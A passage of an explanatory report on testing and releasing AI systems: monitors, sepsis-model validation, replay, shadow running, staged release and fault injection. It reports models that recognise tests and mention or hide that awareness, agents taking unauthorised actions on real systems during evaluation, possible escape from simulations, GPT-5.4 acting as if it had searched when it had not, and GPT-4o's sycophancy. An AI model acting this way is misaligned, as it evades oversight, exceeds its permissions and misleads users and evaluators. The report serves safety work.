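An unnecessary intervention wastes time or money when a cart can brake or a reactor can shut down, but in an aircraft it can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. As its specification required, a monitor treated any reading of a roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

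For systems that must keep running, Littlewood and Rushby consider a monitor that detects a fault, blocks the wrong action and hands the job to another part of the host system, which must be able to take over. The monitor must also rarely miss failures or raise false alarms. A 1 in 1,000 chance that it could miss a failure may be good enough, but if a false alarm would do serious harm, they suggest that the chance of a fault that could cause one might have to be as low as 1 in a million. Good tests can relax that requirement by showing that false alarms would be rare even with such a fault.

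Designers can sometimes create a fallback by requiring it to do less. Burns and Littlewood's simple channel performs only the critical functions, and it may have more time to respond if the safety deadline is later than the efficiency deadline. The utility could return to its traditional reserve rule whenever the model's output looks wrong. That rule might cost more, but operators have years of experience with it.

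Other tasks have no safe fallback. One is choosing which customers to cut off in a grid emergency, where ERCOT sees a possible use for a language model's advice. If such a model acted on its own, a guard that blocked every cut could let the whole grid fail, while one that always cut off the same districts could leave people without heat unnecessarily. Handing the decision to an operator helps only if she has time to make it. Engineers could still prove that the system never cuts off a hospital or disconnects more than a set number of megawatts at once. Those limits would be useful, but they would allow thousands of different cuts, some of them terrible. Engineers can find out how well the model chooses among them only by testing it in conditions close to a real emergency.

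## How closely can tests before release reproduce real operating conditions?

Hardly anyone can stage a grid emergency to test how a model performs. Ordinary conditions are easier to reproduce, but tests often fail to match them too. A well-known example comes from American hospitals.

### A sepsis alarm outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

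Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 University of Michigan patients, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

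In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and so didn't match what doctors needed to know. He said Epic hadn't necessarily made a mistake in its calculations. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high score after the order can count as a success in a test on old records even though the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

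*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. This time the AUCs, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

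The new version still performed very differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and another had to set it at 37. A hospital that copied the higher setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Even with the right setting, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

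### Models that recognise a test

The sepsis model does not distinguish test records from records from a ward. Other software can behave differently when it is being tested. The engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites that scandal as a warning about tests before release. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

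In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of model use, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two apart. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best, so later ones will probably do better.

OpenAI found an even sharper difference using its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled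 came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act on it if it does. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, provided that it answers honestly. Some models show that they have noticed a test unprompted in the reasoning they write before they answer. In 26.8% of runs of OpenAI's tests for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that users don't share, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

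A model's internal numbers may distinguish tests from real use even when its answers don't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal numbers are open to inspection. A simple formula applied to those numbers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the formula's score poorly predicted which answers did. An AUC just above 0.7 is modest, and test questions also differ from real chats in style and subject, so the formula may partly reflect those differences. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude that a model was unaware of a test just because its answers gave no sign of awareness.

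Some safety tests are already hard to interpret because models appear to recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered the results weak evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of this.

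### Replaying real data

Engineers can make tests more realistic by using the field, the environment where the system really operates. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) classifies tests by where they run, following Bertolino and colleagues. In-house tests use data from the field in the developer's own environment. Field tests run in the live environment, either offline on a separate copy of the system or online on the system people are relying on. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) calls in-house tests "ex-vivo" and tests in the live environment "in-vivo".

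Replay is the simplest in-house method. The hypothetical utility that sets its reserve by forecast could store a year of weather forecasts and meter readings, run a new model on them and compare its output with actual demand. The test would include the real mix of ordinary days, holidays and storms, and a computer can process all 8,760 hours in minutes.

Tests on recorded data have to give the model only what it would have seen at the time. Weather and metering companies often correct their data later, so an archive may hold a reading for 4 pm that didn't arrive until the next morning. A model tested on that archive gets information it won't have in service. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) lists lost data among the things that tests on historical data miss, along with users' reactions and differences between the future and the past. Storing arrival times and gaps with the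 data lets tests reproduce some of the data loss.

Replay works much less well for an agent, because each action affects what happens next. Suppose a new agent has a 95% chance of choosing the same action as the old one at each step. After 20 steps, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its runs still match the recording. In the others, the new agent has sent a command that wasn't sent during the recording, so the recording doesn't contain the response.

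### Shadow running, and the grid that never responds

In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs while the old one keeps doing the job, and engineers record the new version's outputs without acting on them. In Bertolino and colleagues' terms, this is an offline field test. The utility's new model would have to handle late weather data, missing meter readings and a busy server as they occur, and a bad forecast would harm nobody.

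A month of shadow running may be too short to show whether a model meets the 1-in-100 requirement. A month has about 720 hours, so demand should exceed the high forecast about seven times if the model meets the requirement, and about 14 times if it is twice as bad. Random variation could easily produce 10 in either case. A whole winter of shadow running would give clearer numbers, but it would not show how the model performs in heatwaves.

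A longer test doesn't fix the main weakness, which is that a forecast nobody acts on has no effect on the grid. Suppose the old model forecasts 5,000 MW for 6 pm and the new one forecasts 5,300 MW. Demand turns out to be 5,280 MW, so the new model seems to be off by only 20 MW. But customers saw only the old forecast. If the utility had published the new one, some might have cut back to avoid high prices, bringing demand down to 5,150 MW. The new model's error would then have been 150 MW.

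The shadow record also leaves out how the utility would have used the new model's forecast. Operators didn't have to decide whether to trust it, and no power station had to start because of it, so nobody learned whether the extra capacity would have arrived in time. If the new model had forecast too little, the old model's reserve would have covered the shortage, and the mistake would appear in the log as an error of a few megawatts, even if it could have caused a power cut in live use.

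The 2026 sepsis study had a similar problem. After switching to the new version, the hospitals kept calculating the old version's scores silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. The old version did worse everywhere, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. But the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the study identified sepsis partly from the antibiotics and laboratory cultures that doctors ordered. The new version's alerts could prompt those orders, making its predictions more likely to be counted as correct. The old version didn't have this advantage because it was no longer sending alerts.

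Wong and colleagues found that the rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. A company that replaces a system already in use will often face the same constraint.

### Simulations that answer back

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. Unlike a recording, it can respond to commands the real system has never received. The utility could let its new model set the reserve on a simulated grid, then remove a power station and check whether customers still have power.

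The twin's answer depends on its equations and on the numbers in them. When a grid loses generation, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of about

f × L / (2 × H × G)

where f is the normal frequency, L is the power lost and G is the capacity of the generators still running. H describes how much energy their spinning parts store, measured in seconds of full output. With f at 60 hertz, L at 300 MW, G at 5,000 MW and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.45 hertz a second. If automatic switches start cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, the reserve has about 1.6 seconds to respond.

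Now suppose solar farms, which have no heavy spinning parts, have replaced some of the older power stations, and H is really 3 seconds. The frequency falls by 0.6 hertz a second, leaving only 1.2 seconds. A battery that takes 1.4 seconds to respond would prevent the power cut in the twin but not on the grid. Engineers can check a twin against data from ordinary days, but those data are a weak test of these numbers. They have the least data for rare emergencies, which is when they most need the twin. Customers' reactions to a price are even harder to simulate, because no equation describes them well.

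A hardware-in-the-loop rig replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. Engineers connect the actual control computer to a simulator, which produces the signals the computer would receive from sensors and calculates the effects of its commands. The rig can expose timing faults that a purely simulated test misses. For example, a model might take 20 milliseconds to run on a developer's machine but 120 milliseconds on the vehicle's computer, when the brakes require a new command every 100 milliseconds. Engineers can also unplug a sensor to see what happens without putting a passenger at risk. But the road is still simulated, and real equipment can't run faster than real time, so testing a thousand hours of operation takes a thousand hours on the rig.

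### A robot vacuum in place of a car

Some tests are too dangerous to run on the real system and depend on physical details that are hard to simulate. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a 2024 NIST white paper, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues suggest testing a safer system that works in a similar way. For example, a robot vacuum could stand in for a self-driving car in tests of obstacle avoidance.

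The process has five phases. Engineers first assess the risk of the critical system. They then look for stand-ins by comparing its surroundings, purpose, operation, algorithms and development methods with those of other machines. Next, they run the same kinds of task on the candidates and the critical system to check that they are alike. They then write misuse cases, which describe how things could go wrong, and finally test them. Engineers can use several stand-ins in sequence, starting with the vacuum, then a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower, before moving to the car.

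Using a robot vacuum as a stand-in for a car lets engineers test with real sensors, floors and clutter, but not at the car's speed and weight. If both machines brake at 5 metres per second squared, a vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second stops in 9 millimetres, while a car moving at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres. If the program takes a fifth of a second longer to spot an obstacle, the vacuum travels another 6 centimetres and the car another 6 metres. An obstacle-avoidance program could therefore work perfectly on the vacuum and be far too slow for a motorway.

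Laplante and colleagues say that the method depends on showing and measuring similarity. Their own example suggests that this is still a long way off, since they give the vacuum a 9 on a scale of 0 to 9 for risk to people, the same as the car. They acknowledge that the scales are arbitrary and expect each industry to refine them. For now, a stand-in is probably most useful for finding faults. If a program drives a vacuum into a chair leg, the fault is worth investigating before anyone puts the program in a car, but running the vacuum without trouble proves little about how the program would drive the car.

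### A shared testbed for the power sector

Small utilities may be unable to afford a realistic test environment. In April 2026 the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where utilities, grid operators, suppliers and researchers can upload a model and attack it in various ways. Edwards (2026) writes in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* that the platform measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal private data or perform worse when something fails.

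The Department of Energy's AI testbed includes an attacker, which replay and shadow running mostly lack because few recorded days include an attack. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains that everyone also runs the same tests, so a utility can see which of several models is the most robust and by how much.

But users upload a model without most of its host system. If the invented utility submitted its forecasting model, the test wouldn't include the weather feed, the dispatch rules or the operator. The model that wins the comparison might be the wrong choice for a utility whose data feed is easier to attack than any model. Shared tests also tend to become less useful as suppliers learn to do well on them, unless the organisers keep changing the tests.

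### Tests made from real conversations

For language models, tests built from past user conversations may come closest to real conditions. OpenAI researchers described such a method in December 2025 and have since tried it on a much larger scale. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation, remove the model's last reply and everything after it, and have an unreleased model write a new reply. Another model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind forecasts how often it will occur after release, and the company can later check this forecast against real traffic.

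The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. Among types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half between versions, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a test made from prompts that had caused trouble before. However, when the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, simply guessing that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the method.

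The method also removed most of the clues that a test was taking place. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the rebuilt conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests. This was the easiest case because the original conversations had also come from GPT-5.2, whereas a new model normally has to continue conversations that an older one began. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affected how much it seemed like a test, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

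In one forecast, the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the test set-up and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

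Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a command's result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that day, past tool results and read-only access to some services. A judge model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about what guessing would produce.

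Even a large sample can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A utility would have far fewer test cases. If its language model reads 20 outage reports a day, a year of reports gives 7,300 cases. If the model passes all of them, the result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 2,400 reports, by the 3/p rule.

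### When a realistic test reaches real systems

The most realistic way to test an agent is to give it working tools and a live connection. Williams and colleagues point out that such a test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that this happened in 2026, when models under evaluation took unauthorised actions on real systems outside the test.

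OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, and says that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in service. Incidents are useful as test cases, but relying on them is undesirable because the failures have to happen in real use first.

Testing on a live connection becomes more dangerous as the number of runs grows. An agent that takes one harmful action in 10,000 runs would take about three during the 30,000 runs that the 3/p rule calls for. These would be real accidents on a live connection, whereas testers could safely learn from them in a sealed environment.

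A model's ability to recognise tests adds to the risk. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no real consequences. If the testers overlooked a way out of the simulation, the model may reach a stranger's computer and treat it as part of the exercise.

Testers must set limits outside the model, through network settings and permissions that the agent can't change, rather than rely on telling it what is off limits. Somebody should check that these barriers work before the first run. Outside services can be simulated or read-only. A person or program independent of the agent should watch the whole sequence of actions and be able to stop it, since steps that look harmless one at a time can together have an effect that nobody approved.

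Each of these precautions makes the test a little less like real use and may give the model another clue that it is being tested. They are still worth taking for a system that could harm strangers. If the utility wanted to test an agent that sends commands to power stations, it could connect the agent to a digital twin with no connection to the real grid. The engineers would learn which commands the agent sends in an emergency, but not whether the real power stations would carry them out in time.

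## How can a system be tested while it is already in service?

Shadow running can't show how people and equipment respond to a new version's outputs. To learn that, a company has to put the new version into service and, while it collects evidence, limit the harm the version can cause. The usual method is staged release, in which the company gives the new version to a small share of users or sites and widens its use only if the measurements stay good.

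### Staged release, step by step

Suppose the maker of the clinic's door alarm has sold it to 2,000 clinics and wants to replace the model in all of them. It has to choose which clinics get the new version first. It can safely start with its own office and a few volunteer clinics, where people expect problems and report them. But the volunteers may have newer cameras and better lighting than other clinics, so their results are weak evidence about the overall failure rate. To estimate that rate, the maker needs a random sample, so it could next install the new version in a random 1% of clinics, then 10%, then 50%.

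Before the release starts, the maker should write down what it will measure, how long each stage will last and which results will stop the release. Otherwise, someone keen to release can pick a favourable measure afterwards. The rule might be to withdraw the new version at once if any alarm stops working, withdraw it after ten days if it makes significantly more mistakes than the old one, and otherwise widen the release. Checking the results more often makes a false positive more likely. If the two versions are equally good and the maker tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of finding one at least once. That is tolerable if a false positive only delays the release.

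The measures also have to separate different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that records that leave out the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Suppose the old alarm gives 90 false alarms and misses 10 open doors in 10,000 door openings, while the new one gives 45 false alarms and misses 20. Total mistakes fall from 100 to 65, but the number of missed open doors doubles.

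The maker then compares the new version with the old one over the same days, in clinics chosen in the same way. If a heatwave changes how nurses use the fridges, it affects both groups of clinics. Comparing the new version with last month's results would mix the effects of the weather and the update.

The maker widens the release if the results are good and otherwise goes back to the old version. Engineers should rehearse going back, because it can fail too. For example, the new version may have saved its records in a format that the old one can't read.

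### How many cases the comparison needs

Let p₁ be the old version's failure rate per use and p₂ the higher rate that the company wants to be able to detect. Each group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions. For a 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. The number z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The first factor is then (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

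For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the term in square brackets is 0.0247 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 7,700 cases. The last column of the table gives the average number of extra failures the worse version causes over that many cases.

| Rise in failure rate per use | Cases in each group | Additional failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 39 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 23 |
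| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 23.5 million | 24 |

A smaller comparison, with 1,000 cases in each group, would give the company only a 17% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one.

The formula also assumes independent cases, but cases from the same site resemble one another. If each site supplies m cases and the correlation between them is ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases. With 500 door openings from each clinic and a correlation of only 0.01, the maker would need about six times as many, which means about 93 clinics in each group instead of 16.

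If people use a product 10 million times a day, testing a new version on 1% of uses provides 100,000 cases a day. The company could detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.02% in under three days. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in a million would take nearly eight months, which is longer than many versions stay in service.

The last column matters even more when failures are serious. However rare failures are, about 24 additional ones will occur before a doubled failure rate is detected. That is a minor harm if each failure is a garbled sentence, but no one should accept it if each is a death. When failures can kill, a company has to investigate every death and watch for near misses, without waiting for statistical significance.

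Staged release is good at catching failures that are frequent, appear soon and affect something the company measures. If a fault crashes 3% of machines, releasing to 100 machines gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Staged release is poor at catching rare or slow failures, such as a gradual loss of skill among operators. It can also miss effects that depend on how large a share of users receives the new version. If a forecast of high demand would lead all of a utility's customers to cut their use by 130 MW, showing it to 1% of them might cut demand by 1.3 MW, which nobody would notice.

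### An update with no stages

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software watches customers' computers for attacks. In 2024, the company already released new versions of the sensor, the program that runs on each computer, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that, to counter new attacks quickly, the company also sent out small files of rules describing suspicious behaviour, and these were not released in stages. They were ordinary pattern-matching rules, separate from the product's AI models.

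On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a rule file that crashed Windows. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs defined for this type of rule and the 20 that the sensor supplied. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. A new rule required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist.

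CrowdStrike had reasons to trust the file because this type of rule had passed a stress test in March and four earlier rules had worked in service. However, those four rules and the 12 automated test cases all accepted any value for the 21st input, so the earlier successes were evidence only about rules that ignored that input.

The file reached Windows computers that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices crashed, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among other organisations. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that were already stuck crashing and restarting, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to come back online.

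If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one computer in 1,000, about 8,500 computers would have received it. The crash happened the next time Windows notified the sensor about a certain kind of communication between programs, so the company would probably have seen the problem within minutes. It would have needed to count computers that stopped sending data, since a crashed computer may be unable to report an error. CrowdStrike now sends each rule to a small group first, then to successively larger ones, and collects data between steps. This gives attackers a little more time, but the delay seems reasonable for a file that can stop a hospital's computers.

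### An update that passed its live test

OpenAI ran a live comparison before it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well in most tests on stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway over 24 and 25 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

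The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's specification discourages sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions. It began restoring the old version on Monday, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

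The live comparison measured users' approval, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to OpenAI's training signals. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, so a larger or longer comparison would probably have strengthened the case for the wrong decision. OpenAI says the comparison lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. It also says that each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, and that the problem may have come from combining them.

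OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when its metrics are good. Expert judgement is harder to put into a stopping rule than an error rate, but a company can at least decide in advance who may stop a release without a statistically significant result.

### Causing failures on purpose

A staged release shows how the host system copes with failures that happen to occur during the trial. Engineers can also cause faults deliberately instead of waiting for a failure, which is called fault injection. Chaos engineering is fault injection in large networked systems, often while customers are using them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to a set of tools at Netflix called the Simian Army.

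A live experiment starts with a hypothesis that could be wrong. The hypothetical utility that sets its reserve by forecast might predict that if the model's output goes missing, the dispatch code will switch to the traditional reserve rule within a minute and the reserve will never fall below 200 MW. Engineers then limit the experiment's scope so that a wrong hypothesis does no harm. They might block the forecast for ten minutes on a mild spring night, with extra power stations already running. They also set abort conditions, so that the forecast is restored automatically if the reserve falls below 250 MW, or when an operator presses a button.

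A missing output is the easiest fault to inject. Engineers can also deliver the output late, repeat yesterday's, or send an impossible value such as −400 MW. These faults test whether the surrounding code detects problems that a simple rule could catch. A wrong but plausible output is a harder test. If the model forecasts 4,700 MW when it should forecast 5,000 MW, the number passes every format check, and only an operator or a second model is likely to detect the error.

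Deliberately making the demand forecast too low on a live grid could cause the shortage the utility fears. The engineers could instead make it 300 MW too high, which would keep unneeded power on standby for an evening. If nobody notices, the utility has good reason to doubt that anyone would notice a forecast that was too low.

Researchers have begun running such experiments on language-model agents. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a message from an agent that plans a program to one that writes it, and labels the delay in the log so that engineers can trace its effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) uses matched runs to study how communication faults affect groups of agents, including failures that raise no error. It also cites AgentChaos, a tool that comes closest to injecting a wrong AI output because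 it alters the language model's own replies.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) models its faults on incidents from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP, a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The faults can be permanent, brief or intermittent. The main finding is that companies can't count on a bigger model to cope better when a tool fails. Because the incidents are only those people reported publicly, the researchers recommend their method as a stress test, not as a way to certify an agent.

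These experiments use benchmark tasks and test set-ups. There seems to be no public account of an essential service injecting wrong AI outputs while customers depend on it. Planning the experiments also takes a lot of skilled work, although *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to plan them, run them and repair the weaknesses they reveal.

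### Widening use as the record grows

A company also has to decide how fast to widen a release when it has seen no failures. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a way to calculate how much more driving a self-driving car's record without failures can justify at an acceptable risk. They don't try to show that the car meets its lifetime target.

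The assessor starts with a probability P that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap. If it does have one, let x be the chance that it would still have got through its driving so far without a mishap. The chance that it gets through k times as much further driving is then

(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. With P at 80% and k at 3, that value is about 0.61. The clean record lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 20% to 13%. A faulty car would have about a 78% chance of a mishap during the next period, so the overall risk is about 10%.

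In the fleet example from Bishop and colleagues, one test car drives for a month without a mishap. This justifies three car-months of further driving at a risk of at most 10%, so the company runs three cars in the second month. It runs nine in the third. If there are still no mishaps, the fleet has completed 13 car-months, which justify another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars.

The calculation doesn't cover the first month, because there is no record yet. The worst case in that month is a 20% chance of a mishap, twice the limit for later months. The company has to reduce that risk another way, such as with a safety driver.

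The next table gives the value of P that an assessor needs, depending on how far she wants to extend the record and how sure she wants to be that no mishap will occur.

| Further use, as a multiple of the clean record | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 time | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 times | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

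An assessor who wants to predict how a car will perform over 100 times the distance it has already driven needs to be about as confident before that driving as she wants to be after it. The driving record helps much more when the prediction covers a short further distance. If she initially gives even odds that the car has no dangerous fault, she can reach 95% confidence about a further distance one-fifth as long as the one already driven.

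A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a company adds cars at a constant rate, t years of clean driving justify only another (√(k + 1) − 1)t years of use. When k is 5, each clean year justifies about 1.45 more years instead of five. In one of the paper's examples, the company quadruples production after five years, and the period it can justify falls from 7.2 years to 4.5.

The method assumes that neither the car nor the conditions change, so an update or a first winter can invalidate the calculation. It also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Zhao found that doubts about this limit what a clean record can prove. After a single mishap, the argument no longer holds. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since a car that should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres shouldn't have one in its first 100,000. They expect the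 method to work best for machines with narrow tasks in closed places, such as trucks in a mine. A car on public roads is unlikely to be free of dangerous faults, so they replace "no fault" with a very low accident rate. This is a good approximation only for about the first 100 car-months.

The talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) rejects bootstrapping for self-driving cars, concluding that testing cars on public roads without a driver is unsafe and that building up miles in stages doesn't fix this. The 20% risk in the first month supports the objection. A company can partly answer it by making each expansion depend on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A near miss that contradicts the argument would then stop the expansion. Bootstrapping is still useful for showing when a planned expansion is too fast for the evidence.

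### Consent, lasting harm and systems with no small share

People in the first stage of a release take a risk for the benefit of everyone who comes later, often without being asked. Every release exposes people to unknown faults, and a staged one exposes fewer, but that doesn't justify leaving the choice to the company. OpenAI has said it may add an early phase for volunteers, and CrowdStrike now lets customers choose when and where they receive new rules. However, volunteers make the sample less representative, and a hospital's agreement to an update doesn't mean its patients have agreed.

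Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer. In an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for cautious, graduated rollouts "as in clinical trials" when AI may affect users' mental health. They also note that the EU's AI Act requires consent and a withdrawal plan for real-world tests of high-risk systems. When bystanders can't consent, as on a road, the company needs enough evidence to expect the first stage to go well before it begins. It shouldn't use the public to find faults that a simulator or a test track could have revealed.

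Withdrawing a new version also doesn't undo what it has already done. A patient may have received the wrong dose, or an agent may have sent private records to a stranger. If a company has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

It makes sense to release an agent in stages by kind of action as well as by number of users. The agent could begin by drafting commands for a person to approve, then carry out commands that are easy to reverse, and only later, if ever, be allowed to do anything permanent. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar scheme from Amazon's cloud business, in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight and automatically loses some of its autonomy when the system detects a security problem.

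A utility with one grid can't give a new reserve model to 1% of it, but it can give the model a small share of the decision. It could set the reserve at

old model's figure + w × (new model's figure − old model's figure)

and begin with w at 0.1. If the old model asks for 300 MW and the new one for 220 MW, the utility holds 292 MW. The risk is small, but so is the evidence, because cutting the reserve by 8 MW will rarely make a visible difference.

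The utility could also use the two models on alternate days. If the reserve runs short in 1 hour out of 100 under the old model, detecting a rise to 2 in 100 takes about 2,300 hours with each model, or just over six months in total. In practice it would take longer, because a heatwave affects many hours together. Each day also affects the next, because batteries that one model drains in the evening may still be low the next morning.

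Testing in service doesn't help much with a model that decides which customers to cut off in a grid emergency. Such an emergency may come once in ten years, so a staged release could run for years without testing the model on a real one. When one does come, the utility needs the whole decision at once.

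## What can monitoring detect, and how soon?

During a staged release, a company can compare the new version with the old one over the same days. Once every site has the new version, it has to compare the system with the system's own past behavior or with a fixed limit. It has to keep doing this as long as the system runs, because the model, the data feeds and the world can change.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

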